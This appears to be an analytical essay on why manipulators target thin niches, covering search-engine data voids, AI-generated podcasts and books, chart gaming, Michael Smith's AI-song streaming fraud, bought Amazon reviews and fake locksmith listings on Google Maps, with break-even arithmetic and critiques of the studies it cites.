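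Under the break-even rule, if c fell 13-fold a year and nothing else changed, the number of profitable niches would rise 13-fold a year. It won't rise that fast for long, partly because a manipulator also pays for things besides text. Suppose writing costs 30 cents a page, and hosting and accounts cost another 5 cents. With the worked example's other numbers, about 143,000 niches are profitable. If writing then gets 725 times cheaper, as the science answers did, the number rises to about 992,000, a sevenfold increase. Even free text would only raise it to a million. Once text is nearly free, the manipulator's costs depend mostly on what platforms charge for an account or a listing.

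The 13-fold figure may also not apply to spam. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest soon after AI first reaches it, slowing to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Filler text about knitting needs much less ability than PhD-level science, and models have been able to write it for years, so its price is probably falling at the slower rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, which is lower than Epoch AI's estimate but still enough to change, within a year or two, which niches are worth attacking.

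### A podcast network at $1 an episode

Manipulators rarely disclose their finances, but Inception Point AI, a company that made podcasts with AI, has publicly described its costs. Whether it was manipulating anything is debatable. It made thousands of automated shows, but nobody has reported that it faked listeners, and its hosts were supposed to tell listeners that they were AI. A manipulator would have similar costs.

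TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* (2025) describes a company with eight employees that spent about $1 on each episode. An episode needed only 20 listeners to make a profit, because automated advertising filled the breaks. That implies about 5 cents of income per listener. Subjects included local weather reports and pollen counts. The chief executive, Jeanine Wright, said, "Riches are in the niches, for sure," and explained that the company didn't think about getting a show into the top 10.

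Wright also argued that, at such a low price, the company could take risks on subjects that had never been commercially viable and serve people for whom nobody had made anything. This is a fair point, since the rule that lets spam into a thin niche also lets in a useful programme about pollen. But an advertiser pays for a listener whether or not the episode was any good. A journalist at Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, listened to 19 of the company's episodes and heard startling groans, randomly repeated words and recitations of basic facts. Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* looked at the company's knitting show, chosen at random, and found no disclosure that it was AI-generated, though reviewers had worked out that it was.

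Based on the company's own figures, the episodes appear to have covered their marginal cost. TheWrap reported 12 million downloads and at least 175,000 episodes, an average of about 69 downloads per episode, more than three times the break-even number. A few popular episodes could account for many of those downloads.

A business also has to pay its staff. If each of the 12 million downloads had earned 5 cents, they would have brought in $600,000 over roughly two years. Subtracting $175,000 for the episodes leaves $425,000, which probably wouldn't pay eight people for that long. A manipulator can use the break-even rule to decide which niches to add, but the combined profits still have to cover the fixed costs. This is much easier for a lone spammer.

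The network has since shrunk from the 4,749 shows that Indicator counted in its listings in 2025. Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) reported on 29 September that only 300 were active and that the company was no longer trying to make money from them. Wright acknowledged that some of the publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention", but told Podnews that the catalogue was never a stunt. She also defined AI slop as the work of people who make as much content as they can, as cheaply as they can, "in order to be able to monetize the delta", a description that Podnews said sounded familiar. The delta is the gap between p·v_i and c.

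Low costs evidently weren't enough to keep the network going. It could have shrunk because the income was disappointing or because the company found a better business. The company now calls itself Liquid Studios and says it transforms existing content instead of generating it from nothing. In October 2026, Liquid Studios (2026) announced a pilot with Podnews to make a daily video from the audio its editor, James Cridland, already records.

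## What do search engines show when few honest pages match a query?

A spam page on an obscure subject earns money only if people see it, and a search engine will often show it to them because it has nothing better to show. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), danah boyd, who wrote the report on data voids with Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing, recalls that search engines at the time never told anyone that there wasn't enough information. Their designers had built them to return "something, anything".

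The page with the highest score ranks first, even if that score is poor. Suppose n honest pages match a query, and someone adds a junk page that the engine rates no better or worse than the others on average. The junk page is then equally likely to land in any position. Its chance of ranking first is 1/(n + 1), and its chance of reaching the top ten is 10/(n + 1), or 100% if n is 9 or less.

| Honest pages | Chance of first place | Chance of a top-ten place |
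|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 100% |
| 99 | 1% | 10% |
| 99,999 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

If a spammer adds m junk pages to n honest ones and each page is equally likely to rank first, the chance that a junk page does is m/(n + m). With twenty junk pages and four honest ones, that is five in six. The spammer's real odds are lower on a popular subject, since spam is usually worse than the competing pages, but they may be higher on an obscure one, because only the spammer wrote a page for that exact phrase.

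The top ten results matter because few people look further. In the 2018 version of their report, Golebiewski and boyd wrote that under 3% of Bing queries lead someone to a second page of results. They gave the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people with few relevant pages about it. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page came from services such as AccuWeather and Yellowpages.com, whose software makes a page for every town in the country. Hardly anyone had searched for the place on Bing that February, except probably the two researchers. They judged that anyone could fairly easily reach the first page by writing some new pages and doing a little search optimisation.

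An engine could instead refuse to show anything below some minimum standard. But a hobbyist's page about an unfashionable subject may have no links and hardly any visitors, so by those measures it looks much like spam. Deleting bad pages doesn't work for long either. Golebiewski and boyd point out that new bad pages can replace them if nobody writes good ones.

### Five kinds of void

A query can match few honest pages even when much has been written about its subject. Historians have written extensively about the Holocaust, but their pages seldom contain the words "did the Holocaust happen", and for years people who typed that question found sites run by deniers. In their 2019 report, Golebiewski and boyd call this kind of void a problematic query and describe four other kinds.

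Breaking news creates voids when people suddenly search for something that almost nobody had searched for before. On 5 November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. People on several forums tried to tie the town, and then the gunman, to the left-wing movement Antifa. They posted on Twitter and Reddit, knowing that search engines promote those sites when they have nothing else to show, and within hours they had influenced the first page of results and the suggested searches on Google or Bing. They also used fake accounts to send journalists questions and false hints. Newsweek reported on the campaign under a headline that began "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders". The headline went on to attribute the claim to far-right media, but Nieman Lab showed that Google's results page cut that part off.

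Manipulators can also introduce a new term and write most of the pages that a search for it will find. "Crisis actor" used to mean somebody who plays a victim in an emergency drill. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, conspiracy theorists used it to claim that the victims of real attacks were fakes, and they spent years building up material around the phrase. In 2018 they called David Hogg, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, a crisis actor. CNN interviewed him so that he could deny it, and many viewers then searched for the phrase and found the conspiracy theorists' pages.

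Outdated terms are ones people still search for after writers have stopped using them. Much of the discussion once called "social justice" moved to "racial justice" and "economic justice", so an engine that favours recent pages has little new writing to show under the old name. Fragmented concepts occur when people with different politics use different words for the same thing. After the Catholic Church's 2018 abuse scandal, searches for "Vatican pedophiles" and "Vatican sexual abuse" returned different results.

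These problems can occur without a manipulator. The 2018 version of the report had a category for voids that merely reflect prejudice, such as image searches for "CEO" that returned dozens of white men. According to the 2019 report, Bing and Google can fix results for problematic and outdated queries more easily than for new terms or breaking news, because somebody else must first write the missing pages for those.

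How long a data void lasts depends a good deal on how many people notice it. *Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared Google's search-interest figures with the dates of news stories and Wikipedia edits. For every term examined, some mainstream coverage came before the peak in searches. When a delayed vote count in the 2020 Iowa caucuses set off rumours of rigging, several outlets had addressed them by the time searches spiked. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, by contrast, the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story hours or days after most people had stopped searching, although the San Antonio Express and some blogs were quicker.

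The timelines were made without seeing which results people got, so they show only what a good search engine could have found. The distinction between a spike in searches and the long tail is still useful. A spike exposes many people to bad pages for a few hours or days. Few people see bad pages in the long tail, but those pages can stay at the top for years, as the "crisis actor" pages did, because news organizations have no reason to write anything better.

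### Telling people what to search for

Someone who ranks first for a phrase that nobody searches for gains nothing until people start searching for it, so the usual next step is to get them to do that.

Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had read about the killing of Trayvon Martin on Wikipedia and then searched Google for a phrase about black-on-white crime. The first site he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white nationalist group. Hardly anyone outside that movement had written pages using the phrase. After news coverage of the murders added other pages that used it, white nationalists switched to a different phrase, which took little effort. Roof's account of his own conversion is weak evidence about its cause, and in her 2024 essay boyd warns against blaming algorithms for something that loneliness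 and recruitment also help cause.

In other cases, people have openly urged others to search. Tripodi, Garcia and Marwick (2023), in *'Do your own research'*, describe a theory that the furniture retailer Wayfair was selling trafficked children disguised as expensive cabinets. It spread in the summer of 2020 among followers of QAnon, who believe that a ring of Satanist paedophiles runs much of society. Believers told doubters to enter a product's stock number, plus a short code, into the Russian search engine Yandex. Disturbing pictures of children came up, which looked like proof. But any string of characters with the same code would have brought them up, because the code matched the name of a Russian image site that Google and Bing block.

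Tripodi and her colleagues argue that people trust a conclusion more if they feel they reached it themselves, much as they overvalue furniture they have assembled. Tripodi calls this the "IKEA effect of misinformation". She also told *Scientific American* ("How Search Engines Boost Misinformation") that people often assume somebody has vetted the top results.

Even academic search has topics with few honest results. Google Scholar includes almost any PDF laid out like a paper, so it lists hundreds of articles from The Occidental Quarterly, a white supremacist magazine. One of them argues for "pigmentocracy", a society ranked by skin colour. Tripodi and colleagues found anti-racist papers in peer-reviewed journals that cited the article for the concept, apparently without having read it. Each such citation helps the article rank higher.

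A search directive is a post or picture that could prompt someone to search. For *Identifying Search Directives on Social Media*, Robertson, Dunphy and colleagues (2023) collected 3.9 million links on Twitter that led to a page of search results, 85% of them on Google. Most had nothing to do with propaganda. The most common query was "amas vote", from fans voting in the American Music Awards, and the two busiest accounts were bots that posted whatever song a radio station was playing. President Biden used a search directive in January 2022 to tell people how to find a Covid test.

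The harmful ones were often commercial. On a single day in April 2023, 98 accounts posted 2,657 replies containing a link that ran through DuckDuckGo to a YouTube video promoting a cryptocurrency scam. The accounts scattered random punctuation through the text to keep the replies from looking identical. The scammers were using only DuckDuckGo's reputation, not its rankings, so the case is weak evidence about voids.

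The researchers' medical example fits the theory better. The earliest instruction they found to search for the antiparasitic drug ivermectin together with cancer dates from May 2021, and the earliest fact-check they found is from February 2023. For nearly two years, people who followed the suggestion would have had trouble finding anyone who had checked the claim and rejected it.

### Does searching make false stories more believable?

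*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, Nature, 2023) reports five experiments with Americans that tested whether searching usually exposes falsehoods, as advice to search assumes. Participants judged whether popular news articles were true, mostly within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles at the same time.

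In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before answering. This made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true, an increase of 19%. On a seven-point scale of how true the article seemed, the rise was small and could have been due to chance.

In the next three experiments, the same people rated an article before and after searching. Belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points for fresh stories and by 6.6 points for the same stories three to six months later. Of those who had correctly called a fresh story false, 17.6% switched to calling it true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way. Some of these people might have changed their minds on a second look without searching, so the randomized experiments are better evidence.

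Searching had not become more helpful three to six months later, which is a little surprising because fact-checkers had had more time by then. But many false stories never get a fact-check, and their subjects may be too minor for a reliable outlet to cover.

Another experiment, in June 2020, used only false stories about Covid, and searching still raised belief in them by 6.7 points even though the subject was heavily covered. So heavy coverage of a subject doesn't protect a reader who searches for a particular false claim. Unreliable publishers tend to use distinctive phrases and copy one another's stories, so someone who types one of those phrases into Google may get five versions of the same article, which looks like corroboration.

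In the last experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their top ten Google results. Searching again increased belief in false stories, mostly among people whose results came from low-quality sources. The experiment did not assign those results at random, so people who got poor results may have differed from the rest in ways that also made them easier to convince. Tech Policy Press' *New research suggests online search can increase belief in misinformation* notes that low digital literacy was strongly associated with landing in a data void.

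Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, which suggests that its effect comes partly from making any unfamiliar story feel confirmed. But searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them, and the videos' average credibility score fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers had rated the videos low to begin with, so they may have known what to look for.

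### How common are bad results?

Google puts three kinds of warning banner above its results. One says there aren't many good matches for the search, another says the results are changing quickly, and a third, introduced in 2022, says there aren't many great results and some may be unreliable. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) used these banners to look for data voids. They took 1.4 million distinct queries from links that people had posted on social media between 2006 and 2023, and ran them all on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

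In each round of searches, about 1% of the queries produced a banner, and at least 98% of those banners were about poor matches. The warning about unreliable results appeared for 301 queries (0.021%) in October 2023, 0.015% in March 2024, and none in September 2024. The researchers think Google probably dropped it around August 2024, a few months before a presidential election.

The results had hardly improved. Only about a third of the pages Google returned for a query were still there five months later, but the average quality of the sites rose from 0.782 to 0.792 over the whole study, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several published ratings. Many of the queries that had once triggered the warning, including one about a conspiracy theory involving parasitic lizards, returned much the same sort of sites without it.

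The warnings were inconsistent while they lasted. In June 2024 the researchers reran the original 301 queries about every four hours for more than two weeks. Forty queries always triggered the warning, 166 never did, and 90 sometimes did. A search that combined mRNA vaccines' active ingredient with prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease, triggered it 56 times out of 73. The warning never appeared for a query restricted to a particular website, even a site with a quality score of zero. Anyone can exploit this by posting such a search as a link, because Google doesn't tell the person who clicks it that the results come from one site.

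Because Google's banners were so rare, the researchers estimated the number of low-quality voids in two other ways. The simpler method counts a results page as a void if its sites have an average quality score of 0.5 or less. By this measure, 0.83% of queries led to a void in the first wave, 0.72% in the second and 0.63% in the third. The other method used a neural network trained on the pages where Google had placed the warning. It flagged 1.16%, 0.44% and 0.72% of results pages in the three waves. That is 58 times as many as Google had marked in October 2023 and 29 times as many as in March 2024.

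In testing, the network caught 78% of the pages with a warning, and 92% of the pages it flagged did have one. Three-quarters of the test pages had no warning, so these figures imply that the network wrongly flagged about 2% of those pages, which is more than the share of voids it was supposed to measure. The researchers therefore had good reason to count only pages on which the network was at least 90% confident, but an error rate of even a few tenths of a percent would still account for much of the lowest estimate. Some of these errors may have been real voids, though, because an error only means that Google hadn't shown a warning, and Google's warnings came and went by the hour.

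The simpler method gives rates in the same range, which is reassuring, but the methods don't always agree about which pages are bad. Of the pages that carried Google's warning in October 2023, only 17.9% averaged 0.5 or less for quality.

The quality scores are also less useful for thin niches because they cover only about 11,500 sites. In the first wave, some 890,000 of the 1.4 million results pages included at least one scored site other than a social media platform. The other half a million or so had none. Researchers score sites that enough people have heard of, and a machine-written site about beekeeping software is unlikely to be among them. The scores are best at finding well-known sites that publish political and medical nonsense.

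Both the low-quality and the poor-match banners were more common for queries that Google estimated had fewer total results, and for queries that returned less-visited sites. This held in every wave in which the banners appeared. It shows an association between scarcity and Google's judgement of quality, but nobody checked whether anyone had manipulated those pages.

### What the sample leaves out

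People choose which search queries to post on social media, often because the results are striking or funny or support a point, so voids could be more common in this sample than in ordinary Google searches. The researchers suspect the opposite, partly because only about 0.1% of their queries contained a term from their list of conspiracy-related words, and they regard their figures as a lower bound. The evidence doesn't settle the question.

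The sample also counts each distinct query once, however many people search for it, so "weather" and the lizard query have equal weight. If voids occur mostly among rare queries, the network's average void rate of 0.77% among distinct queries could correspond to a much smaller share of searches. Robertson and colleagues multiply that rate by an assumed 5 billion searches a day to get 38.5 million daily encounters with a void. They acknowledge that their queries aren't representative, and the figure is best read as an illustration.

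Most of the queries were years old when the researchers ran them, so a void that opened after an attack in 2016 would normally have closed long before 2023. Nearly all the queries were in English, and voids are probably more common in languages with fewer pages. The data also don't include how many people clicked on a bad result or believed it.

Williams, Carragher and Carley (2024), in *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines*, start with unreliable sites and look for the searches that lead to them. They call terms for which these sites rank highly "dredge words". This is an efficient way to find voids, and by combining it with data on links between sites and on social media posts, they discovered unreliable sites that weren't yet on any list. The method can't show how common voids are, because it only finds queries where unreliable sites do well. They also found that dredge words have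 strong connections to online shopping platforms as well as to social media, so the problem isn't limited to propaganda.

### Obituaries for sale

The names of private people are among the queries that match the fewest pages. Golebiewski and boyd reported that in August 2019, the top YouTube result for the name of a Sandy Hook victim's father was a video calling him a crisis actor because he had smiled.

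Obituary spam exploits the shortage of honest pages for profit. When an ordinary person dies, friends and former colleagues search for the name, sometimes before the family has published anything. Spam sites attract these searches with machine-written obituaries surrounded by advertising. As with breaking news, people search before reliable pages exist, but no newspaper will fill the gap. The only honest competitor may be a funeral home's notice a few days later.

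The arithmetic is similar to that for doorway pages. Suppose a page costs 5 cents to make, sixty people search for the dead person's name in the week after the death, and each visit earns a cent in advertising. If half of them click on the spam page, it earns 30 cents. A person who spent half an hour writing it would earn 60 cents an hour, but software can make a page for every death notice or memorial post it finds, and each page covers its cost after five visits.

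Software that generates an obituary from only a name, a town and a date has to pad the text or make things up. A wrong cause of death or an invented surviving relative doesn't reduce the spammer's income, because the advertiser has already paid for the visit. The family is best able to spot the mistake, but they are busy arranging a funeral and have probably never had to compete for a place in Google's results.

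## What has happened in small sales categories, charts and local listings?

Shops, music charts and maps also rank things that few people buy, play or look for. Sales figures or court records document several cases of manipulation there, so we can check which of the four conditions helped the manipulator: few signals to outweigh, a low cost per niche, little competing content or few people watching.

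### A best-seller that sold three copies

Amazon awards a best-seller badge to the top title in each of its book categories, including categories with hardly any sales. In 2016 the publicist Brent Underwood tested how little it would take to earn one by making an e-book out of a photograph of his own foot. According to TeleRead, a site about e-books, he filed it under transpersonal psychology and Freemasonry, which few authors used, and priced it at 99 cents. He then bought a copy and got a couple of friends to do the same, and the book went to number one.

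Underwood's *What Does It Take to Be A 'Best-Selling Author'?* (2016) reported that becoming one took $3 and five minutes. Underwood was making fun of authors who call themselves best-sellers, and of the services that charge them thousands of dollars for the title. The Millions' *Everyone Gets a Badge* (2016) reported that his foot book had earned the best-seller badge in several categories with three sales, and that a publisher had since brought it out in paperback.

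Underwood's book reached the top mainly because it had few competing sales to outweigh. Hardly anyone was checking either, since Amazon approved a book with nothing in it. But Underwood did everything by hand and as a demonstration, so his book is not evidence of how often people do this for profit. He presumably lost the top spot as soon as another book on Freemasonry sold a few copies, though an author who wants to be called a best-seller needs the badge only long enough to take a screenshot.

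### Machine-written books

AI can now produce a book in minutes. 404 Media, a technology news site, found mushroom foraging guides on Amazon that ChatGPT had probably written, with no notice to buyers. The reporter could find no other books or online presence for the author named on two of them. Some poisonous mushrooms look much like edible ones, so a poor description could kill someone.

The best-known counts of such books come from Originality.ai, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. One of its studies covered books that appeared in Amazon's "Herbal Remedies" subcategory in the first nine months of 2025. The Week's *Beware! that herbal remedy book in Amazon wishlist* (2025) reports that the company judged 82% of them likely to be at least partly AI-written and found some suspicious text in 96%. In another study, the detector classified 77% of 844 books in "Success",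 a branch of self-help, as likely AI-written, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Those books were published between 31 August and 28 November 2025.

Detectors of this kind use patterns in the wording to estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage. They can mistake formulaic human prose for machine prose, and blurbs for self-help books are formulaic. They can also miss machine prose that somebody has edited. In the "Success" study the company scanned the product description, the author's biography and the sample pages, so a book could be flagged even if its author wrote every chapter and used a chatbot only for the blurb. The company also sells detectors, which gives it a commercial interest in finding a lot of machine-written text.

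How much could false alarms matter? Suppose that the detector catches every AI-written book and also wrongly flags a fraction f of the human-written ones. If the true share of AI books is p, the share it flags is

p + f(1 − p)

If the detector wrongly flags 10% of human-written books, a 77% flag rate implies that about 74% of the books are AI-written. For that share to be as low as half, the detector would have to flag 54% of human-written books, which would make it nearly useless. So false alarms alone probably don't explain the result. The figures for books with at least some suspicious text are more sensitive to false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written passages, and its mistakes are independent, then 14% of entirely human books will have at least one flagged passage among three.

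A share of titles is also not a share of readers. In the "Success" study, human-written books averaged 129 reviews each and the probable AI ones 26. Multiplying out, the AI books made up 77% of the titles but had only about 40% of the reviews. (The study covered only books that averaged four stars or more, so it left out any that buyers had ignored or hated.)

These subjects aren't especially thin, either. More than nine new books a day met the study's criteria for "Success", so authors there had plenty of competition. One herbal title that Originality.ai's detector flagged reached number one in several subcategories and at one point ranked 2,014th among all books on Amazon, which purchases by three friends couldn't have achieved. The very low cost of producing another book and the lack of anyone checking it seem to have mattered more than any scarcity of genuine books or sales. The company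 also chose which subjects to study, and without similar counts for subjects such as crime novels, its figures can't show that small categories suffered more than large ones.

### The top of a country chart

In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an act Billboard described as AI-powered, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. Reporters had no human singer to interview. Good Morning America's *What to know about the AI-generated country song* (2025) described artists' alarm at the song's success.

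The chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy. Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) mentions estimates of around 3,000 sales. Particle.news' *AI-Made ‘Walk My Walk’ Holds No. 1 on Billboard’s Country Digital Sales*, a summary of other outlets' stories, reports roughly 2,500, based on data from Luminate, which tracks music sales. At $1.29 a song, a common price for a download, 2,500 copies would cost a little over $3,200.

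Country music is one of the most popular genres in America, but this chart measured little activity because listeners had moved to streaming. It kept its old name, and a manipulator had few signals to outweigh.

Nobody has shown that any of the purchases were fake. The act had more than 2 million monthly listeners on Spotify, according to Particle.news, and some of them may have liked the song. It is also not certain that AI made it, since the detection tools that reporters tried put the probability at between 60% and 90%. The case is good evidence that the threshold was low, because a human band could have done the same by spending $3,200 on its own song, but it is poor evidence of manipulation.

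The song drew wide attention only after it had reached the top. FOX6's *Walk My Walk* (2025) called it the most-downloaded country song in the US, which was true but sounds like a much bigger achievement than it was. Underwood's badge had the same effect. A small ranking that belongs to a famous company can be worth far more than its sales suggest, because most people who hear "Billboard number one" or "Amazon best-seller" don't ask which list.

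According to the same FOX6 story, Billboard had by then counted at least seven AI or AI-assisted songs on its charts. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 60% of the 9,000 people surveyed in eight countries for the French streaming service Deezer thought fully AI-generated tracks should not appear in major charts alongside human ones. Excluding them would keep out Breaking Rust, but it wouldn't change the number of sales needed to reach number one.

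### Four billion plays that nobody heard

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, wanted the songs he owned to stay obscure. From 2017 to 2024 he used automated accounts to play them on Spotify, Apple Music and other services, and collected the royalties.

Streaming services divide a royalty pool in proportion to plays, and the pool is usually a fixed share of their revenue. If there are G genuine plays and F fake ones, a fraction F/(G + F) of the pool goes to the fake plays, and every genuine artist's royalties fall by the same fraction.

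The indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024) quotes an email Smith sent himself in October 2017 to work out his income. He had 1,040 accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day, for 661,440 daily plays in total. At half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

Smith owned too few songs. Had he divided those plays among 100 songs, each would have had about 6,600 a day, a lot for unknown music. Among 10,000 songs, each would have had 66 a day, and among 100,000, fewer than seven. A distributor, one of the companies that deliver music to the streaming services, warned him about one song in March 2018. That October it told him that it had received several reports of abuse and planned to withdraw all his releases. Smith denied everything. The following May he wrote to a collaborator, "If we get too many streams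 on one song it comes down."

Smith solved the problem with AI-generated songs. In 2018 he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company, which agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming income, whichever was greater. At the minimum fee, a song cost between 20 cents and $2. Smith gave the songs and their supposed artists randomly generated names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball". The executive joked in an email that this was "instant music". Its quality hardly mattered, because only software was playing it. By June 2019 the scheme was making about $110,000 a month, and Smith was asking for another 10,000 songs so that he could spread the plays out further.

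The bots produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Their daily rate that month was about four times that of 2017. If Smith had 200,000 songs by then (prosecutors put it at "hundreds of thousands"), each song got about 13 plays a day, divided among several services. Fake plays on that scale are very hard to tell from ordinary fluctuations, as are fake sales of shop items that sell four copies a week.

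Smith boasted in February 2024 that the music had generated over 4 billion plays and $12 million since 2019. That is about 0.3 cents a play, or $60 a song over five years if there were 200,000 songs. A single song would earn too little to motivate fraud, but by the break-even rule the extra songs were well worth adding.

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for close to four years. His conviction was the first for streaming fraud in the US, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

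Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected any artists. Prosecutors and the music industry disputed this. The royalty formula supports them, but it also shows why his lawyers could make the argument. Suppose a service had a billion genuine plays a day and Smith added his 661,440. An artist who earned $1,000 a month would lose 66 cents. No single artist would notice the loss, though the losses add up to millions.

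Two of the four conditions mattered here. Each song cost very little, and nobody had much reason to look closely at any one of them. It didn't matter whether there were few signals to outweigh, because Smith wasn't trying to outrank anybody. He created his own long tail of songs and hid his activity in it. A streaming service and a distributor had both accused him of fraud by March 2019, but he continued for about five more years.

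### What Deezer receives

Smith needed a supplier under contract, but anyone can now make a song with an app. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all deliveries, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the company's announcement of a button that will remove such music from a user's search results. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* had reported in July 2026 that the share had reached half.

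Hardly anyone listens to AI tracks on Deezer. They account for between 1% and 3% of plays, and the company found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. Together, these figures put genuine listening to AI music at roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. The estimate is rough because "up to" leaves room for less fraud and the figures may not cover the same months.

Deezer doesn't pay royalties on plays it identifies as fake, and by August 2026 it had removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations. Listeners are unlikely to identify AI tracks themselves. In a 2025 test, people heard two AI songs and one by humans, and 97% couldn't tell which was which.

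In its November survey Deezer published a figure that seems to contradict all this. Of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users surveyed thought that they had none. But "at least one" is a very sensitive measure. If a fraction q of the tracks that people save are AI-generated, and a person has saved n tracks, the chance of having at least one is

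1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For someone with 500 saved tracks, this reaches 57% when q is 0.17%, or about one track in 600. That is close to the share of genuine listening calculated above.

The measure is equally sensitive to mistakes. If Deezer's detector wrongly flagged one human track in 600, 57% of people with 500 tracks would appear to have AI music even if none did. The same error rate would barely change the finding that half of new uploads are AI-generated. Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, so the warning about Originality.ai's commercial interest also applies to Deezer, but the upload figure doesn't depend on the detector being especially good.

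### The people who sell five-star reviews

Not all fake signals are automated. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied Amazon sellers who ran private Facebook groups where they asked people to buy a product and give it five stars in return for a refund. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered a small payment, averaging $6.24. On an average day in 2020, the researchers found 23 such groups, with about 16,000 members each.

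Research assistants joined the Facebook groups, picked posts more or less at random, regardless of product type, and found each product on Amazon. They identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers tracked these products' ratings, prices and sales ranks, and compared them with about 200,000 others that appeared in the same search results. This evidence is unusually direct, since most studies of fake reviews have to infer which reviews are fake, but it covers only sellers who recruited on Facebook.

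Most of the 1,500 products soliciting reviews were neither new nor bad, nor in obscure categories. The largest category, beauty and personal care, accounted for 13% of them, and the most common product, the humidifier, for about 1%. The median product had been on sale for five months when the researchers first saw it soliciting reviews, and only 17 were in their first week. The products had an average rating of 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products. Almost none were from well-known brands.

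They did have few reviews, with a median of 45, though the median competitor had only 59. By the rating formula, a product with 45 reviews averaging 4.3 stars needs 18 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.5, while one with 451 reviews, the competitors' mean, needs 180.

Sales had typically been slipping before a seller started buying reviews. Afterwards the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Ratings stayed higher for only two to four weeks, while sales rank stayed improved for more than four. Sales fell significantly once the campaign ended. New products gained more at first but declined in much the same way.

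Sellers might also have been advertising or cutting prices at the time, so the researchers isolated the effect of the reviews by using a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before then got little benefit from them but were otherwise similar to the rest, so they served as a control group. The comparison showed that fake reviews caused sales to rise.

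Buyers seem to have regretted their purchases. After the campaigns, the share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for young products, and those reviews were more likely to cite poor quality. This counts against the theory that sellers use fake reviews to get buyers to give good new products fair consideration. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, by which time the sellers had already profited.

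He and colleagues also calculated how many extra genuine sales it takes to pay for one fake review. The seller loses the product itself, Amazon's commission, sales tax and a payment fee. If λ is the share of the price left after production costs, and the commission is 8%, the number is

(1.175 − λ)/(λ − 0.08)

A $25 product that costs $15 to make has a λ of 0.4 and needs 2.4 extra sales, while one that costs $20 to make needs 8.1.

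This suggests why the buyers included sellers of humidifiers but, as far as anyone knows, not many sellers of beekeeping equipment. To pay for 18 fake reviews at 2.4 sales each, a seller needs about 44 extra genuine sales. In a category with four sales a week in total, that is every sale for 11 weeks. Small categories need fewer fake signals, but when each one costs money, there may not be enough customers to pay for them. Of the four conditions, only the scarcity of signals helped the buyers much, and signals were scarce for individual products more than for their categories.

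The researchers considered fake bad reviews of competitors unlikely, partly because the attacker has to buy the rival's product at full price and partly because customers who are put off may go to a third seller. The second reason doesn't apply in a category with only two sellers, where the attacker is the only alternative.

### Locksmiths on the map

A fake business on Google Maps can make a lot of money from one customer. For example, someone who is locked out searches for a locksmith, calls a number that looks local and gets a low quote. When the job is done, the locksmith demands much more.

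Huang, Grundman and colleagues (2017), in *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps*, studied more than 100,000 listings that appeared on the map between June 2014 and September 2015 and that Google later suspended for abuse. Locksmiths made up about a quarter of them. In the US, the researchers measured the share of active listings that were abusive on an average day, and the share of users' views that went to abusive listings:

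| Type of business | Share of listings | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Locksmiths | 42.7% | 11.1% |
| Plumbers, electricians and other contractors | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Restaurants and other food | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Hotels | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| All businesses | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Abuse was rare overall but extreme among locksmiths. Google's ranking reduced how often people saw abusive locksmith listings, which received only about a quarter of the views they would have had if Google had chosen listings at random.

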